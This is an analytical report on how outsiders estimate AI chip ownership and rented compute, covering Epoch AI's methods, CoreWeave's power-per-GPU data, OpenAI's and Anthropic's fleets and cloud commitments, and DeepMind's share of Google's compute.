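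Epoch AI assigns every TPU made through 2025 to Google, which until then rented TPUs to customers but did not sell them. That rule no longer works for 2026 because Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* includes TPUs for Anthropic among the shipments that Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said were increasing. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take about 600,000 chips in 2026, or 10 to 20% of the year's TPU production. It estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with a combined 2 million H100e, in the third quarter alone. If Anthropic received 10 to 20% of that computing power, counting it all as Google's would assign 200,000 to 400,000 H100e to the wrong owner.

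It may also be unclear who owns the chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance computing for Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it closed a first tranche of $35 billion for Anthropic in June. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

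All Trainium chips count as Amazon's, although Anthropic is their main user. Revenue is little help in estimating their number because Amazon makes them for its own cloud. Epoch AI started with two large data centres that Amazon had built for Anthropic. Satellite images and company statements suggested that these held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then had to guess what fraction of all Trainium2 chips were at the two sites, and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI adopted that number, which removed about 720,000 H100e from its estimate. Its count for the two sites may well have been right, since it was well below Amazon's total.

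AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in selling AI chips to other companies, reports its AI chips and ordinary server processors as one business, so Epoch AI has only a few figures for the AI chips alone, such as a statement that they earned AMD more than $5 billion in 2024. To divide the chips among buyers, Epoch AI relies on Omdia's estimates that Meta bought about 50% of AMD's main AI chip that year, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%. It treats the Meta and Microsoft figures as overestimates, and for 2025 it uses a range of 30 to 60% for Meta's share. Errors in these shares have little effect on the world total because AMD sells much less than Nvidia.

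Chips made for the Chinese market, together with all of Huawei's, go to Chinese customers as a group.

Epoch AI had better evidence than sales for two owners of Nvidia chips, xAI and CoreWeave. It counts xAI's chips from the capacity of the Colossus sites, which held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. CoreWeave told investors that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it published only its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of that year, equal to 781,000 H100e, after allowing for the higher power consumption of newer chips. At typical rental prices, those GPUs would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's revenue of $5.1 billion.

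### Who owned the most at the end of 2025

Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e, or about a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of that, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Google was a smaller Nvidia customer than Microsoft or Meta, so an estimate based only on Nvidia chips would have ranked it well below them. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, but both make far fewer of their own chips than Google does.

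The same dataset shows the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rising from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives lower figures, about 60% and two-thirds, probably because of a double count. Epoch AI (2026) reports in a changelog that until April 15, 2026 it counted Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. If the hyperscalers owned 14.2 million H100e out of 20 million, their share was 71%. Adding another million to the total would have lowered it to 68%, or about two-thirds.

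The dates do not fit perfectly, because the article that launched the dataset on April 6 already put the share at over 70%. Epoch AI may have edited the article later or calculated the share from a total without the error. Either way, 71% is the better figure because it matches *AI Chip Sales*.

Epoch AI warns that the intervals for two companies can overlap even when one clearly has more chips, because uncertainty over Nvidia's total sales affects all of its customers at once. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 8 and 16 million H100e, and company A has 21% of them and company B 13%. A then has 1.7 to 3.4 million and B has 1.0 to 2.1 million, but A has more than B whatever the total is. Microsoft's lead over Meta in Nvidia chips is therefore more certain than it looks from their separate intervals. This applies less to a comparison between Google and Microsoft, which also depends on the separate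 estimate for TPUs.

The ownership shares are nearly a year old, and they go out of date quickly because chip sales are growing so fast. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, almost as much as for the whole year to January 2025. It is unclear whether the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute kept rising in 2026. Their share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 59% in July 2025 to 55% in July 2026. But the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters, and most of those chips probably went to Google.

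### What sales figures miss

Some chips are in warehouses. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30% of a quarter's sales, and Epoch AI does not assign it to any owner. Other chips have left Nvidia but not reached their owner. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, so *AI Chip Owners* may count chips as Microsoft's while they are still on an assembly line. Owners must also install the chips before they can use them, which adds a further delay.

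Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to companies that Epoch AI groups under "Other", probably mostly neoclouds. Nvidia says 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", a loose marketing term for projects that give countries outside the United States their own computing capacity. Companies usually own these projects, even when governments promote them. Tesla is one of the few buyers in the "Other" group with a published figure, 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Intel and Cerebras, probably make up less than 10% of the world's compute.

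This makes sales figures less useful for checking a cap on R&D compute. An undeclared fleet of 200,000 H100e could let a company do twice the permitted research, but it would be only 1% of the world's total, too small to detect given the uncertainty about Nvidia's prices. Sales figures can show that a company owns roughly 3 million H100e rather than 1 million, but they cannot rule out an undeclared fleet of that size.

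The totals also include retired chips, but even if owners had scrapped every chip sold before February 2024, those chips would make up less than a fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. Their sales brought in only 19% of the $263.5 billion that Nvidia earned from computing between February 2022 and October 2025, and they delivered less computing power per dollar than newer chips.

The largest gap in sales figures is that they don't show who uses the chips. They can attribute 5 million H100e to Google without showing how many Google DeepMind gets, and the chips OpenAI rents appear only under its suppliers.

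## Estimating rented compute from disclosed power and spending

Outsiders estimate how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic rent by converting the electrical capacity of the developers' data centres, or their cloud bills, into H100e. The power method depends on how many watts each chip accounts for, and the spending method on the hourly price of renting a chip.

### Watts per GPU at CoreWeave

CoreWeave is useful for calibrating the power method because it has published both its GPU count and its power capacity. When it registered to sell shares in March 2025, it gave both figures for three year-ends, and Epoch AI used them to work out the power needed per GPU.

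| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity | Average per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | 588 W |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | 1,321 W |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1,440 W |

The average rose because CoreWeave started with many low-power graphics cards and later bought mostly H100s. The 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts it added in 2024 work out to 1,472 watts per GPU, which is therefore a better estimate for the H100 than the average for the whole fleet.

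Almost all of the GPUs added that year were H100s or the closely related H200s, since CoreWeave installed no Blackwells until early 2025. Each GPU is rated at 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the network use the remainder. Nvidia's server specifications give nearly the same result. A standard H100 server needs 1,275 watts per GPU, and adding 14% for equipment outside the server gives 1,454 watts. If CoreWeave had included cooling and electrical losses, the figure would have been about 1,700 to 2,000 watts, so it was almost certainly reporting IT power.

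For 2025 CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which reached 420, 470, 590 and 850 megawatts at the ends of the four quarters. The number of chips this implies depends on their type, because a B200 needs about 2,080 watts, more than an H100. An additional 100 megawatts could power 68,000 H100s, or 48,000 B200s with the computing power of 122,000 H100s. Assuming the wrong chip would therefore put an estimate of computing power off by a factor of 1.8, even if the megawatts were known exactly.

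Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China. For the first half of 2025, it assumed that CoreWeave installed the chips one quarter after buying them. It shortened this lag to about five weeks for the fourth quarter, because by then CoreWeave was installing Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a building, and a longer wait would have left billions of dollars' worth of chips in storage. On these assumptions, the 490 megawatts added in 2025 held about 247,000 GPUs. That brought the fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.

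The interval is probably too narrow. It allows for errors in the figures for Nvidia's sales, the lag and the power each Blackwell needs, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave's mix of chips differed from that of Nvidia's other customers. CoreWeave was early to offer new chips, so it may have had more Blackwells than the estimate implies.

In its check against CoreWeave's revenue, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and a Blackwell for $3, and that customers rent 80% of the capacity. It calculated revenue of $4.93 billion for 2025, 3% below the actual $5.1 billion.

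This check mostly tests the part of the fleet that was already known. The 250,000 GPUs from the end of 2024 would have generated 250,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.8, or $3.5 billion, which is 71% of the calculated revenue. More than half of the new capacity arrived in the last quarter, so it would have generated only about $0.3 billion. If Epoch AI had overestimated that batch by 20%, the calculated revenue would have changed by little more than 1%. Raising the assumed rental rate from 80% to 85% would have changed it by 6%.

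As a second check, Epoch AI multiplied CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by 864 H100e per megawatt, the ratio it had estimated for Stargate Abilene, and got 734,000 H100e. That is close to 781,000, but the match may be a coincidence because Abilene's ratio is oddly low. Abilene uses Blackwells, which should provide about 1,200 H100e per megawatt according to Epoch AI's own power figures.

The watts per GPU are the most useful result for estimating other companies' fleets. CoreWeave's total does not show who uses its chips. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, accounted for 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft may have passed on some of the capacity it rented.

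### OpenAI's power capacity

In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chips much as it did CoreWeave's. OpenAI relied mainly on Nvidia chips in those years and reportedly rents most of them on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for several years. Each year's additions should therefore resemble what Nvidia had recently sold.

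Epoch AI divides the added power among chip types in proportion to each type's total power draw rather than its number of chips. Suppose that in one year Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s, at 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, at 1,000 watts each. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 to H100s and 40 to A100s, which means 40,000 chips of each type.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's estimate has about 1.48 Hoppers in OpenAI's fleet for every Blackwell. That combination draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 watts, or about 4,240 watts, and provides 1.48 + 2.53, or 4.01 H100e. A simplified version of the calculation is then:

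4.01 H100e ÷ 0.00424 MW ≈ 946 H100e per megawatt

1,900 MW × 946 ≈ 1.80 million H100e

The full calculation gives a median of 1.74 million, partly because it includes some A100s, which do less work per watt. The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Much of the uncertainty on the low side comes from whether OpenAI's "gigawatts" refer to IT power or to the power of whole facilities. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance to IT power and 10% to whole facilities. If OpenAI meant whole facilities, the total would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. OpenAI's rounding matters much less for 2025 than for earlier years, because an error of 50 megawatts is 3% of 1.9 gigawatts but 25% of 0.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's published chart to look for more precise figures, but the bars matched the rounded labels.

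Epoch AI also assumes that equipment outside the servers adds between 0% and 35% to the servers' power. CoreWeave's figures for 2024 imply that it adds 15%, close to the middle of that range. Other data centres may differ, but published GPU counts from one or two more of OpenAI's suppliers could narrow the estimate considerably.

OpenAI's figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's high estimate for these chips is 25% of OpenAI's fleet, which would add another 435,000 H100e. The case for leaving them out became stronger in April 2026, when the two companies renegotiated their contract and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from those customers.

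Nvidia's annual report offers some support for an estimate of this size. It says that an "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI usually describes itself, contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue through its cloud purchases in the year to January 2026. If OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e, that was about 13% of the more than 13 million that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Companies often mention customers that account for more than 10% of revenue, but Nvidia did not say whether this one did.

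### OpenAI's cloud bill

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing a year's bill by the price of a year's rental would give the average number of chips during the year, which is well below the number at the end when spending is growing fast. The first step is therefore to estimate the rate of spending on December 31. If spending grows steadily by a factor g each year, then:

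annual rate at year-end = year's total × ln(g) ÷ (1 − 1/g)

For OpenAI, g is 16.3 ÷ 6.8, or 2.4, and the year-end rate is 1.5 times the year's total. OpenAI was therefore spending about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion a year at the end of 2025. Dividing each rate by the hourly price and the 8,760 hours in a year gives the number of H100e. Epoch AI used a more detailed version of this calculation and compared it with the power method.

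| Date | Power method, H100e | Spending method, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The medians for 2025 differ by only 6%. Both intervals are so wide that a match this close is partly luck, but the methods use different evidence and could have disagreed by much more. The spending figure may be slightly low, because OpenAI's leaked accounts show payments of $17.2 billion to Microsoft alone in 2025, although some of that may not have been for chips.

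For 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e, 32% more than the 384,000 from the power method. If spending grew steadily, the higher figure corresponds to a price of about $2.30 an hour for each H100e, and the lower figure to about $3.00. One-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024. The lower figure would therefore make sense if OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices under older contracts, or if its bill included other services. It would also make sense if most of the growth in spending came late in 2025, because annual spending at the end of 2024 would then have been running below the $10.2 billion that steady growth implies.

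Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the dates in question, while the spending method requires assumptions about both prices and growth during the year. That preference seems right for estimating the size of the fleet, but the choice of method affects estimated growth more than estimated size. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

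### Anthropic in 2024 and 2025

No public source gives Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI relied on spending. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Steady growth between these totals would put the rate at the end of 2024 at about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed that growth probably sped up during 2025, which lowers the starting rate to $3.58 billion. It took $1.95 as the price of an H100e-hour:

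$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,600 H100e

Epoch AI ran the estimate many times with different inputs and got a median of 209,000 H100e, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000. The price is the most uncertain input. Anthropic probably paid less than the market rate because it signed long contracts and used cheaper Google and Amazon chips, but its bill may have included more than chip-hours. The same spending would have paid for 272,000 H100e at $1.50 an hour, or 163,000 at $2.50.

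A leaked OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in looking better equipped than its competitor and no obvious way to measure Anthropic's capacity directly, so Epoch AI allowed for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI still considers OpenAI almost certainly right that it had much more compute than Anthropic, since OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

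Nvidia's sales mix would be a poor guide to Anthropic's fleet, because Anthropic also uses Trainium chips and TPUs. Epoch AI put Trainium2's share of the power at about 52%, based on the capacity of Project Rainier, the group of data centres Amazon built for Anthropic. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e, and a megawatt of Nvidia chips or TPUs about 977. The average for the fleet is 865:

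1,377 MW × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The interval is 842,000 to 1.72 million. An error in the Trainium share would have a limited effect, since raising the share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%. The share is also consistent with Amazon's announcement that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts went to Trainium2, Anthropic was using about 58% of those chips, which is plausible because it was by far the largest outside customer for them.

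The memo's figures fit less well with reported spending. Measured by power, Anthropic had about 74% as much capacity as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. If Anthropic had used 1.19 million H100e throughout 2025, its $6.8 billion of cloud spending would work out to 65 cents per H100e per hour, far below the market price. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, paid less per chip, or used chips that do less work per watt. The companies might also count their power or their costs differently.

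Anthropic's S-1 supports the idea that its compute spending grew late in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure cost 160% of revenue that year. On revenue of $4.585 billion, that is about $7.3 billion, 8% more than The Information reported. The first nine months cost $4.4 billion, which leaves about $3 billion, or 40% of the year's total, for the last quarter. Together with the $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026, this implies a rate of nearly $13 billion a year around the start of 2026.

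At that rate, 1.19 million H100e would have cost about $1.22 an hour each. A SemiAnalysis survey from August 2025 implies $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour for three-year contracts. At those prices, Anthropic could have paid for 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e, which is somewhat below Epoch AI's median but well inside its interval. The cheaper Trainium chips and TPUs could explain the difference. The memo's figure therefore looks roughly right, or perhaps slightly too high. It seemed to conflict with spending mostly because a whole year's bill was being compared with capacity on the last day of the year.

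### Anthropic's bill in 2026

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026, according to Parekh. It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and amended it on November 2, November 10 and November 17 (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

Outsiders can use the quarterly compute bill in these documents to estimate the number of chips. The bill rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, as Forlini reported, to $9.9 billion in the third, including the $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute.

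The following calculation applies the spending method separately to the two halves of the third-quarter bill. It uses the SemiAnalysis prices for the multi-year contracts. For short-term compute, it uses a range from $2.00, a common price for an H100-hour, to $4.50, roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX per H100e-hour.

| Part of the bill | Cost | Price per H100e-hour | Average H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
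| Multi-year contracts | $4.9 billion | $1.30–$1.60 | 1.4–1.7 million |
| Short-term commitments | $5.0 billion | $2.00–$4.50 | 0.5–1.1 million |
| Total | $9.9 billion | | 1.9–2.8 million |

Anthropic's average fleet during the quarter was thus probably between 2 and 3 million H100e. The total could be lower, because the bill includes infrastructure other than chips and the multi-year prices are a year old. Even an exact quarterly bill gives a less precise estimate than a power figure from the company would. Much of the uncertainty comes from short-term commitments, since the same $5 billion buys more than twice as many chips at the low end of the price range as at the high end.

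The S-1 also shows that Anthropic owns little of this hardware. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, about 5% of its compute and infrastructure expense. In the same six months, the value of its signed leases that had not yet started rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Many of these leases are part of Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease chips and place them in dedicated buildings run by partners. If the plan goes ahead, more of Anthropic's chips will be outside the large clouds, and estimates based on hyperscalers' fleets will miss more of its compute.

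### Commitments and installed chips

Anthropic's future obligations are far larger than its current bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its $900.9 billion total from the amendment of November 10, and most of that is for compute and supporting infrastructure. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, the total would rent 69 million H100e for a year, more than three times all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025. Anthropic has far less compute than that, partly because the commitments are spread over the years to 2045.

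| Period | Expected payments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | 8% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | 42% |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | 50% |

The first row is the most informative about chips. Its figure is 1.8 times the annualised third-quarter bill, so Anthropic has already contracted for much more compute than it had in the autumn of 2026. The later rows cover chips that mostly do not exist yet, at prices per unit of computing power that outsiders cannot know.

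Some of the money will never buy chips. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings and power early and choose the chips later, because computing hardware becomes outdated much faster than buildings. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's leases of Broadcom equipment run for five years, while some of its agreements for power and data centres run for 20. Under some of these agreements, Anthropic also pays for the gas that on-site generators burn, with no upper limit on the cost. A signed lease provides no computing power until it starts, and the leases outstanding in June start at various times between 2026 and 2028.

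Other commitments depend on events that may not happen. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment was subject to termination rights or unmet conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, buildings or permits. The cloud company Nscale, for example, has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is included in the payments expected through September 2027, so the total for that period is much firmer than the overall total.

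Anthropic's contracts with the three largest clouds are firmer too. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists their minimum values and terms.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall; it can cancel only for a serious breach |
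| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or cancel capacity not yet delivered |

Even these minimums do not show how many chips are working. If Anthropic needs less compute than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, so a payment does not prove that it used the capacity. Suppliers may also deliver capacity later than the contract suggests. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. The table gives averages, but the amounts may rise over the life of each contract.

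Commitments can understate future compute as well as overstate it. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a pessimistic forecast of demand, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay its bills if growth fell short. When demand turns out higher, the company has to buy more compute at short notice, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, and adding up its long-term contracts would have missed those purchases.

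### Why the reported totals differ

Press reports between September and November 2026 put Anthropic's commitments at $475 billion to $900.9 billion. New contracts explain part of the range. The minimum commitment to Google was about $111 billion in the draft that Parekh described in October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it was $114.5 billion in the public filing and $121.3 billion a week later. The minimum for Microsoft rose from about $31 billion in the draft to $44.9 billion.

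The reports also add up different things. In September, *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported a total of $518 billion for compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel. After the public filing, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with leased chips included.

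| Published | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Dina | $518 billion | Compute that Anthropic largely cannot cancel |
| October 21 | Parekh | Up to $750 billion | Draft contracts, with up to $150 billion still in negotiation |
| October 26 | Forlini | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments and a further $125–150 billion for 2028 to 2031 |
| October 26 | Kahn | $475 billion | Cloud purchases only |
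| November 3 | Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September |
| November 14 | EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the next amendment |

About a third of the "at least $475 billion" could disappear without anyone breaching a contract. Kahn attributes $389.9 billion of the total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The minimums for the first three at the time were $110.0 billion, $114.5 billion and $44.9 billion. The remaining $120.5 billion equals the full potential value of Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after an initial period. Another $34.9 billion of the total depends on Lambda's lease.

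Forlini's total includes $125 to 150 billion of TPU compute that Anthropic described as an estimate and left out of its table of obligations. Forlini also describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. If Global Data Center Hub is correct that Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases totalled only about $105 billion on that date, this description cannot be right. The $417 billion is more likely a sum of several contracts, most of them signed in 2026.

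At least one figure for current spending is also wrong or mislabelled. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D in the first half of 2026, which is more than the total compute and infrastructure expense reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as pay. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill, which is consistent with Downing's figure of less than a third. If Kahn's $2.4 billion is right, R&D compute was at most about $6.5 billion.

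OpenAI appears not to have published an S-1. In June 2026 Parekh reported only rumours that it had filed one or was about to, and a confidential filing would not have given outsiders any figures. Outsiders still estimate its compute from the power capacity it has disclosed, reported spending and leaked accounts. A public filing with quarterly compute costs would show how much of OpenAI's spending growth came late in 2025, and therefore whether the power method or the spending method gave the closer estimate for 2024.

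## Estimating the share of AI laboratories inside Google and Meta

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e and Meta about 2.3 million, each more than OpenAI was using. Neither company discloses how much of this goes to its AI laboratory. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs don't publish their own power figures or cloud bills, so outsiders can't use the methods they apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. Instead, they estimate the parent company's fleet from chip sales, then multiply it by the laboratory's estimated share, which they infer from executives' remarks, company accounts and analysts' guesses.

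### A formula for Google DeepMind

Google divides its AI chips between Google Cloud, which serves outside customers, and internal uses. DeepMind's models run on both sides, because most businesses that use Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, do so through Google Cloud. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's part of each side separately:

DeepMind's compute = working fleet × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of internal use)

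The working fleet leaves out chips that Google has bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI assumes that installation takes between one and a half and six months. Google's fleet grew so fast in 2025 that even a delay of about three months excludes nearly a third of its chips.

| Input, end of 2025 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
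| Part in operation | 69% | 55–88% |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's part of cloud | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's part of internal use | 57% | 40–81% |

With the medians, the calculation is:

4.98 million × 0.69 ≈ 3.42 million H100e in operation

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 1.58 million, with an interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. About 0.6 million of the total serves Gemini to cloud customers. The other 0.97 million covers DeepMind's research and Google's own products that run on Gemini, such as the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries above search results.

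The total is therefore larger than what DeepMind's researchers can use, and it is unclear which chips it should include. Google also uses Gemini to judge how well an advertisement fits a search, according to the *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript* from its parent company, Alphabet. One could assign the chips that do this to DeepMind or to the advertising business.

### The half that goes to Google Cloud

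The cloud share is the best sourced of the three percentages. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief, told investors in February 2026 that she expected "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" to go to Cloud that year. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, she put the share at "approximately half or just over half", according to a transcript from Alphabet (2026). For 2025, Epoch AI relies on a press report that Google expected a roughly even split.

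These are forecasts, and Ashkenazi did not say whether she was measuring the chips' speed, power or cost. In February she was answering a question about capital expenditure, so she may have meant the new chips rather than the whole fleet. The split can also change within a year. At the conference she said that Google mostly uses TPUs internally and can move that capacity where it is needed.

The cloud share has little effect on the estimate of DeepMind's total, because DeepMind uses some of the cloud computing power and some of the rest. If the cloud share were 55% instead of 45%, the estimate would fall only from 1.61 million to 1.54 million H100e.

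DeepMind's share of the cloud half is harder to estimate. The rest goes to customers who rent chips, including Anthropic, and to models from other developers. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share by comparing Google with its competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Google third in AI for businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks Gemini's business customers probably needed less than half of the 1.6 to 2 million H100e in the cloud half, and are unlikely to have needed more than 1 million.

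Alphabet publishes one measure of this business. In the last quarter of 2025, its own models processed more than 10 billion tokens a minute for customers who connected to them directly. Outsiders can't convert that into a number of chips without knowing which models processed the tokens, since a small model needs far less compute per token than a large one. Alphabet also cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025, so a conversion rate from January would have been badly out of date by December.

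### DeepMind's part of internal use

Alphabet's accounts include an expense line called "Alphabet-level activities", which the company says mainly reflects shared AI research and development. The line also covers philanthropy, some legal and staff costs, and certain fines. It came to $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the AI R&D in this line was running at perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, close to the $19 billion OpenAI spent on R&D that year.

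Converting this money into chips takes two more guesses. One is how much of it pays for compute and not for staff or data. The other is what an H100e-hour costs Google. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed, and DeepMind pays no profit margin to an outside cloud company, so Epoch AI puts the cost below $1. If half of $17.5 billion went on compute at $1 an hour, then:

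$8.75 billion ÷ ($1 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.0 million H100e

A third of $15 billion at the same price would give 0.57 million H100e, and half of $20 billion at 75 cents would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI concludes only that DeepMind used something like 1 million H100e for R&D, and doesn't use the figure in its main formula. But 1 million for R&D alone would be slightly more than the 0.97 million that Epoch AI's medians imply for all of DeepMind's internal use. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that DeepMind's share of the internal half was above 57%.

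SemiAnalysis estimates that a larger share, roughly 40% of all Google's compute, went to training at DeepMind. This is hard to reconcile with the 50–50 split. If half of the fleet is internal and DeepMind's training takes 40% of the whole, only 10%, or about 340,000 H100e, is left for the Gemini chatbot, search, advertising, YouTube, translation, maps and self-driving cars. Meta's recommendation systems alone probably used more than twice as much, and Google's advertising business earns at least as much as Meta's. Either the 40% is too high, or SemiAnalysis and Ashkenazi were measuring different things. The estimate is best treated as an upper limit on DeepMind's training. It would put DeepMind's share of internal use at 80%, the top of Epoch AI's range.

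Based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), DeepMind used a little under half of Google's compute. The paper splits that compute evenly between cloud and internal use. DeepMind's total would be more than half only if Gemini's share of the cloud half were larger than the share of the internal half used for Google's other work. The median estimates of these shares are 35% and 43%.

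### What Alphabet said about allocation in 2026

On the July earnings call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described how Google allocates its compute (Alphabet, 2026). Google first sets aside the compute it needs to compete in developing the most advanced models. It then supplies products such as Search and YouTube, along with Cloud. Within Cloud, it prioritises serving its own models, and it increasingly tries to meet customers' demand for TPUs by placing the chips in other companies' data centres.

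Pichai gave an order of priority but no percentages. A laboratory can have first priority and still receive a minority of the chips if other users need a great many. Still, his remarks make the lowest values for DeepMind's share less likely for 2026, especially in the cloud half, where Gemini now comes ahead of ordinary rentals. Pichai also said that training Gemini 4 was taking a lot of Google's compute at the time.

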